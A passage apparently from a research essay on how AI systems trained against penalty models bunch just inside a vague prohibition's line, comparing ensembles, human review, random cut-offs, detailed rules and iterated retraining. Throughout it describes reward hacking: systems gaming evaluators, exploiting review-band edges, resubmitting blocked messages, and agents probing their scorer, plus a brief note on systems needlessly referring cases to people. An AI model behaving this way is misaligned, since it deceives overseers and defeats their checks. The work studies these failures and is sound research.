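People gather just inside lines they can see. Economists have found that the incomes people report to tax authorities bunch below thresholds where a higher tax bill begins. But tax thresholds are public, so taxpayers and their accountants can aim for them directly. A system trained against a penalty model gets only scores or verdicts, and has to reach the line by one of the routes described earlier. The tax studies are therefore more useful as a guide to measuring bunching than as evidence of how such a system will behave. Economists compare the number of people just below a threshold with the number they would expect if incomes were spread smoothly around it.

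In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that agents involved in an attack on the company Hugging Face during a July evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked. This incident comes closer to deliberate investigation of an evaluator, but the scorer did not encode a vague prohibition, so the incident is not evidence that a system can find where a model draws the line on a word like "manipulative".

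### The missing experiment

None of these studies uses a vague prohibition, graded human judgements and several equally accurate penalty models, and also measures whether messages cluster at each model's own line. An experiment that did all of this could use the approval task from the message series.

Researchers would first collect perhaps 2,000 approval requests with varying omissions, fabrications and degrees of pressure. They would show each request to 100 people and ask whether it is manipulative, not manipulative or too unclear to say. Raters would also see the log and every other relevant fact, so that none are unsure merely because they lack information. With 100 raters, the standard error for an even split is 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a divisive request from one that nearly everyone condemns.

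They would then train about 20 penalty models on the same labels with different random seeds, choose the cut-offs by the same rule, and keep the models that were equally accurate. Each model would evaluate several copies of one system, all with the same reward for approvals. Only one model should evaluate each copy, because combining models would create a new boundary.

Suppose two penalty models drew their lines at 44 and 63 on a single scale. If each system picked the best of 100 random drafts, the messages should average about 43 and 62. If both systems settled near 50, something other than their penalty models' lines would be guiding them. Real messages have no such scale, but researchers could count how many score just below the cut-off. If 35 per cent of a system's messages fell in this band according to its own penalty model, and an average of 12 per cent did according to the others,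 the 23-point difference would be evidence that the system had adapted to its own model's line, and not just to features that all the models penalize.

Swapping the penalty models partway through training would test this further. If the lines cause the clustering, messages that had gathered below the old line should move to the new one.

A new group of people would then rate the trained systems' messages. If the raters disagree about messages near a penalty model's line, the system is exploiting borderline cases. If nearly all of them call a message manipulative, the penalty model has missed a violation. Scoring that message with the other penalty models would show whether the mistake is specific to one training run or common to all of them.

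The researchers should repeat the experiment with a precise prohibition, such as "Do not leave out a failed test", which anyone can check against the log. The mathematical models predict the same kind of pile-up, because they depend on the evaluator's verdicts and not on what its label means. If that is right, vagueness affects whether the messages in the pile-up break the rule and whether anybody can tell, but it doesn't cause the pile-up.

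The experiment could also separate the senses of locating. Researchers could ask each system to predict its evaluator's verdict on messages that it has never sent and that split the penalty models evenly. Knowing what people usually mean by "manipulative" wouldn't help much with these. A system that predicted its own evaluator better than the others would have learned something about that particular line. To test for probing, researchers could let a system send a series of messages and remember the verdicts, then check whether it gives up reward early to test doubtful messages and uses the results later.

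The first round of ratings alone would require 200,000 judgements, and that kind of expense led Gao and colleagues to use a gold model. A cheaper pilot could replace the human raters with several gold models whose ratings match on clear cases and differ on others. The pilot could show whether messages cluster at each penalty model's line, but people would still have to judge whether those messages are borderline.

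## Alternatives to a single fixed line

If training pushes a system right up to the line its penalty model draws, a developer may want an alternative to a single fixed line. She could take a vote among several models, send doubtful messages to people, choose the cut-off at random, write a longer definition, or keep retraining the penalty model on the system's own messages. To compare these proposals, suppose as before that message x gains x/100 and a flag subtracts 2, so message 52 is the best choice when the line is at 52.

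### Voting among models

Suppose the developer keeps five models, with cut-offs at 44, 48, 52, 57 and 63. If she prohibits a message whenever any model flags it, the line is at 44. If she requires a majority, it is at 52, and if she requires all five, it is at 63. She now chooses a voting rule instead of a cut-off, but each rule still draws one sharp line, and training against the rule will lead a system to that line.

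The new choice, how many models must object before an action is prohibited, is easier to interpret, at least for a supervaluationist. If the five models represented every admissible way of making "manipulation" precise, requiring all five to object would prohibit only definite manipulation, while letting any one model prohibit an action would permit only what is definitely acceptable. A majority rule matches neither standard, but an epistemicist might still prefer it, since the middle of several guesses is often a better estimate than any one of them.

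Real models also make mistakes about clear cases. Suppose each of the five models wrongly flags 2 per cent of clearly acceptable messages and misses 2 per cent of clear violations, independently of the others. The approval rates in the table use the earlier assumption that approval rises from 40 per cent for message 0 to 90 per cent for message 100.

| Prohibit a message if | Where the system settles | Approval rate there | Clearly acceptable messages refused | Clear violations missed |
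|---|---|---|---|---|
| any model flags it | 44 | 62% | 9.6% | almost none |
| at least three models flag it | 52 | 66% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| all five models flag it | 63 | 71.5% | almost none | 9.6% |

When messages vary in several ways, voting can combine five admissible lines into an inadmissible one. Suppose every admissible line prohibits exactly one of three messages, but the lines differ over which. If two models flag message A, two flag B and one flags C, no message has a majority against it, and the system may send all three. If it does, it has definitely manipulated someone, because every admissible line counts one of the three as manipulative. Giving each model a veto prevents this, but the system then refuses all three messages, although each model would have permitted two.

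The table is optimistic because it assumes independent mistakes. Early experiments with ensembles (groups of reward models) tested how much this matters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A larger reward model supplied the labels, and in some experiments the researchers reversed a quarter of them to imitate disagreement among annotators. They then optimized a language model against the average of the five rewards, the lowest of the five, or the average minus a penalty for variance.

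When an answer's score is the lowest reward that any of the models gives it, one low reward is nearly enough to rule the answer out. The researchers saw no overoptimization when they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers this way, but using the average reward led to it when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest reward reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty for departing from the original system prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

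In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. Each model's rewards include an arbitrary constant, so the lowest of five rewards means little unless the models share a zero point. To address this, they added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the rewards for each pair of answers towards zero. Their ensembles beat single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained with different seeds. But all the members shared some mistakes. An assistant trained against an ensemble of five wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data.

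Citing earlier work, Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near a decision boundary but underestimate it far from their training data, where all the members can make the same mistake when extrapolating. If so, disagreement among the five models is a reasonable guide to uncertainty about messages 45 to 63, but a poor one for a calm message full of invented test results. Voting would then help least with missed violations, the more serious failure.

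Newer work explains both the benefit and the limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a learned reward carry over to the true reward when the two are close, and uses this to explain why averaging several reward models helps. The averages only get so close, however. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

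σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6 of its original value, and a hundred models reduce it only to 0.505.

They also prove that the models' scores can't reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose someone raises the supposed true quality of some answers, lowers that of others so that the average stays the same, and adjusts every model's error to compensate. The scores and the disagreement among the models don't change. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires outside evidence about quality. Epistemicists face the same problem with the hidden limit of "manipulative", which could be at 40 or at 60 without changing any votes.

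In a test on 120 maths problems, Afrin and Shihab found that five judges picked slightly better answers than single judges did, and that no voting rule clearly beat the plain average. The language model that wrote the answers got only 3 per cent of them right, so the test could easily have missed real differences between the rules.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation among nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so by a standard formula the nine were worth

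9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. The panel matched the human majority on 72.0 per cent of items, hardly more than the best single model at 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have matched it on about 94 per cent.

An error here means disagreeing with the majority of people, which may not be a mistake on an item that splits people 55 to 45. But disagreement among people explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the shortfall. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and on 29 of those they contradicted the human majority. A unanimous flag is therefore weaker evidence of definite manipulation than the supervaluationist reading suggests.

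Optimization can exploit mistakes that the members of a panel share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that when a system learned school maths from the average verdict of four language models, its reward kept rising late in training while its accuracy fell, much as with one evaluator. Showing the evaluator the correct answer to 1 per cent of the problems substantially reduced the effect. A developer could similarly add some messages whose facts she has checked against the log. This would help with clear violations, but she has no correct answer to supply for message 50.

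### Sending doubtful messages to people

A developer could instead automatically permit messages that score up to 44, prohibit those above 63, and send the rest to a human reviewer. This suits messages that are unclear to the model but would be clear to a reviewer. For example, a reviewer can open a log that the model can't, and may find that the two failed tests were trivial.

But if message 50 is borderline, the reviewer has no further fact to report, or at least none that she can know. Review does provide a person who can give reasons and hear an appeal, which answers part of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' complaint about models settling vague terms alone.

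The review band also has two sharp edges, one between messages 44 and 45 and one between 63 and 64. Nobody can say why message 45 needs a person's attention and message 44 doesn't. This is higher-order vagueness, which earlier looked like an objection to a theory of meaning and here affects how many reviewers to hire. The developer could ask a second group to decide which messages near the edges need review, but she would then have to decide which messages that group sees.

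An optimizer can exploit these edges. Suppose a reviewer objects to a message with the same probability as a randomly chosen annotator, which is 27 per cent for message 45. If an objection carries a penalty of 2, message 45 earns −0.09 on average, while message 44 always earns 0.44. Even if an objection only blocks the message and forfeits its gain, message 45 averages 0.33. The system therefore does best by always sending message 44. The reviewers then have nothing to review, and the developer may wrongly conclude that her system has stopped producing doubtful messages.

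If the system can freely resubmit a blocked message to other reviewers, the upper edge matters instead. A reviewer passes message 63 about 7 per cent of the time, so the system needs about 14 attempts on average to get it through. Making one reviewer's refusal binding on the others would stop this, but the outcome would then depend on who happened to see the message first.

Review takes time even when nobody exploits it. If messages were spread evenly over the series, 19 of every 101 would go to a person. The system might also ask for help when it doesn't need it. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule, similar to supervaluationism, for tasks with incomplete instructions. A system should act if some action is acceptable under every admissible way of completing the instructions, and ask if no single action is. Under this rule, a system facing the five cut-offs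 would send message 44 or a milder one without asking anybody where manipulation begins.

Li and colleagues tested four language models on 4,320 tasks, such as choosing a flat for a group whose preferences are only partly known. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 93 per cent of them. Of its 321 failures, 303 came on tasks where it could simply have acted. The tasks have exact lists of admissible preferences, and a program can compute the right decision, so the results don't show how well a model would recognise a borderline case of a vague word. But they suggest that a system that is good at noticing uncertainty may still refer many cases to people unnecessarily.

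### Drawing the cut-off at random

The developer could move the line at random for each message, so that a system can't settle just inside it. This would mean drawing a new number u uniformly between 0 and 1 for each message and flagging the message if its score s is above u. The chance of a flag is then s, and the expected penalty is 2s. This is the same as the graded penalty in the earlier calculation, so the best choice is again message 32.

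If the cut-off is drawn from the five, the expected penalty rises by 0.4 at each one, which makes message 44 the best choice. If it is drawn from all 41 admissible cut-offs, the best choice is message 30, the last message that all of them permit. But to prevent message 100, the penalty must exceed 0.56 with five cut-offs and 0.7 with 41, compared with 0.48 for a fixed line at 52.

The effect also depends on when the developer draws the cut-off. If the developer draws once and keeps that cut-off throughout training, the line is effectively fixed. If the system writes many drafts, each with its own draw, the randomness helps the system. A draft between 57 and 63 has a one-in-five chance of passing, so with 1,000 random drafts the system would send one that is only about half a message below 63 on average. Using a single draw for all the drafts of a request avoids this, and the system would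 then send messages averaging about 52.8.

A supervaluationist has no objection to choosing at random among admissible cut-offs. J. Robert G. Williams advises resolving indeterminacy at random, but on the condition that each choice constrains later ones, so his advice does not support a fresh draw for every message. For an epistemicist, a random line is a worse guess at the hidden limit than a well-chosen fixed one. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 70, a line at 50 misclassifies 10.2 messages on average, while a line drawn at random from the same range misclassifies 13.7.

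Another drawback is that approvals fall from 66 per cent at message 52 to 56 per cent at message 32. The same message may also pass one day and fail the next, and the only explanation for the people affected is that the random draw came out differently. All these results come from arithmetic. A training algorithm receives only individual flags, which are noisier than the expected penalty, so it would take an experiment to find out whether systems reach the predicted messages.

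### Writing a more detailed definition

The developer could replace "Do not manipulate your overseer" with three instructions: state every failed test in the body of the message, do not invent deadlines, and do not threaten the reader. The message in the original example, which reported the two failures only in an attached log, breaks the first instruction, and anyone can check this without deciding what manipulation is. If message 38 is the first to omit the failures from its body, training against this instruction alone would leave the system at message 37.

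The instruction about threats is less helpful. "You will lose your job over this" is a threat and "Thank you for your time" is not, but "Everyone is waiting for you" could be one, depending on how much pressure the reader thinks it applies. Even the instruction about tests is doubtful in some cases. A system could mention the failures halfway through a long paragraph about successes, and it's unclear how hard they can be to find before the message no longer really reports them. The new wording is still vague, but in fewer cases than the old wording.

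A supervaluationist would count the new instructions as progress because they rule out many lines that the old one allowed. The new instructions may also prohibit something slightly different from manipulation, since a message can leave out a failed test without manipulating a reader who already knows about it. The system would then have to repeat the failures to an engineer who had just reported them, which is a small drawback but a common one with precise rules. An epistemicist would add that a rule anyone can check may still put the line in the wrong place.

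On the single scale, a precise rule about reporting test failures also limits how hard a system presses for approval. A real system could report every failure and still press much harder, so optimization would tend to move it towards whatever behaviour the definition leaves vague.

Longer instructions can also affect a model in ways largely unrelated to the intended distinction. Li and colleagues gave models pairs of similar tasks, where one task called for action and the other called for a question or a change to the request. Spelling out the required form of the answer, in the same words for both tasks, raised the share of pairs that GPT-6 Astra got entirely right from 77 to 98 per cent. If the line moves after a developer adds a page of definitions, the developer therefore needs to check whether the definitions moved it, for instance by testing a page that describes only the format of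 the verdict.

### Retraining on the system's own messages

The developer could also move the line after each round of training. She has people label the messages that the system now sends, retrains the penalty model with those labels, and then trains the system again. This is meant to catch violations that the penalty model missed. If the system starts sending calm messages full of invented results, for example, people can label those messages as violations, which gives the penalty model examples it lacked.

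Suppose the annotators' standards stay the same and the line starts at message 52. The system sends message 52, about 60 per cent of annotators object, and retraining moves the line down. At message 50 the annotators split evenly, so the line stops there. The line is now better placed if the developer wants to follow majority opinion, but it is as sharp as before. An epistemicist will also deny that majority opinion has to match the real limit.

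In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated this cycle four times with small language models, using a larger reward model in place of human annotators. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round worked much better than the alternatives. Starting each round from the original system was reliable but limited how much the system could improve. Systems that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

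Developers can look for a reward model's mistakes before ordinary training exposes them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to find answers that a reward model overrates, and an "auditor" to recognise such answers from the reward model's internal activity. They then used the auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while training another system.

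One of their tests measured how often a system gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised this rate from 34 to 68 per cent. The rate was 50 per cent with an ensemble of reward models, 43 per cent when the researchers retrained the reward model on the overrated answers, and 36 per cent with the auditor. The method also reduced the reward for genuine answers. Among high-scoring answers in three kinds of task, genuine ones kept about 80 per cent of their reward, while exploitative ones kept 5 to 7 per cent.

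The auditor learns from genuine and exploitative examples, so it is another classifier with no label for borderline cases. It could learn to recognise invented test results. But message 50 does not clearly belong to either group, and the auditor's score for it would only add another graded penalty. Beigi and colleagues also concede that the method may not catch failures caused by faults in the preference data. If annotators come to accept worse messages, an auditor that relies on their preferences has no independent standard for correcting them.

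### Drift and the self-torturer

That kind of change could happen gradually. Suppose annotators compare each message with those they have recently seen, and overlook a difference of two messages. The line starts at message 52. Once annotators are used to it, message 54 seems no worse, so they label it acceptable and retraining moves the line to 54. If this repeats, the line reaches 72, which the original readers found clearly manipulative, after ten rounds, and 100 after 24. Each round of labels makes the next small step look acceptable, just as the sorites argument moves from each message to its neighbour.

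Warren Quinn described a similar problem in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him. Each week he may go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back down. Every step seems worth taking, since he gains money and feels no difference. Yet if he keeps going, he will end up in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

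The developer is in a similar position if each round brings a few more approvals and nobody notices the messages getting worse. If she compares each step only with the last one, she has no reason to stop, although she would never agree to go from message 52 to message 100 in a single step. The puzzle remains even if "manipulative" has a hidden limit that one of the steps crosses, as an epistemicist would say, because nobody can tell which step that is in time to stop.

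Her position is better than the self-torturer's in some ways. She can keep old models and go back to them, hire annotators who have never seen the system's recent messages, or compare message 72 directly with message 52. The total harm may also be noticeable even if no single step is, for example as a growing number of faulty payment changes that engineers have approved.

This kind of drift has been argued for but not yet demonstrated. Wolf and colleagues used the same reward model as the annotator in every round, so its standards couldn't change. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators and the systems they train adapt to each other and often settle on shared blind spots, but this is part of a general hypothesis about reward hacking and doesn't establish that human annotators' standards slip. Baumgaertner's suggestion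 that people adjust their categories to recent examples makes it plausible that they do. A direct test would mix some unmarked messages from the first round into every later round and check whether annotators label them differently.

Quinn himself says the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look attractive when he gets there. Many settings would do about equally well, and he needn't show that the one he chose is best. The developer would likewise choose a limit before the first round and reject any retrained model that permits messages beyond it. If she chooses 52, she again has a sharp line that she can't justify over 51 or 53, but she now has a reason not to move it in small steps. She could still let retraining prohibit more messages below the limit. But if the limit turns out to prohibit harmless messages,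 she has to reopen the whole decision instead of letting the next round of labels correct it.
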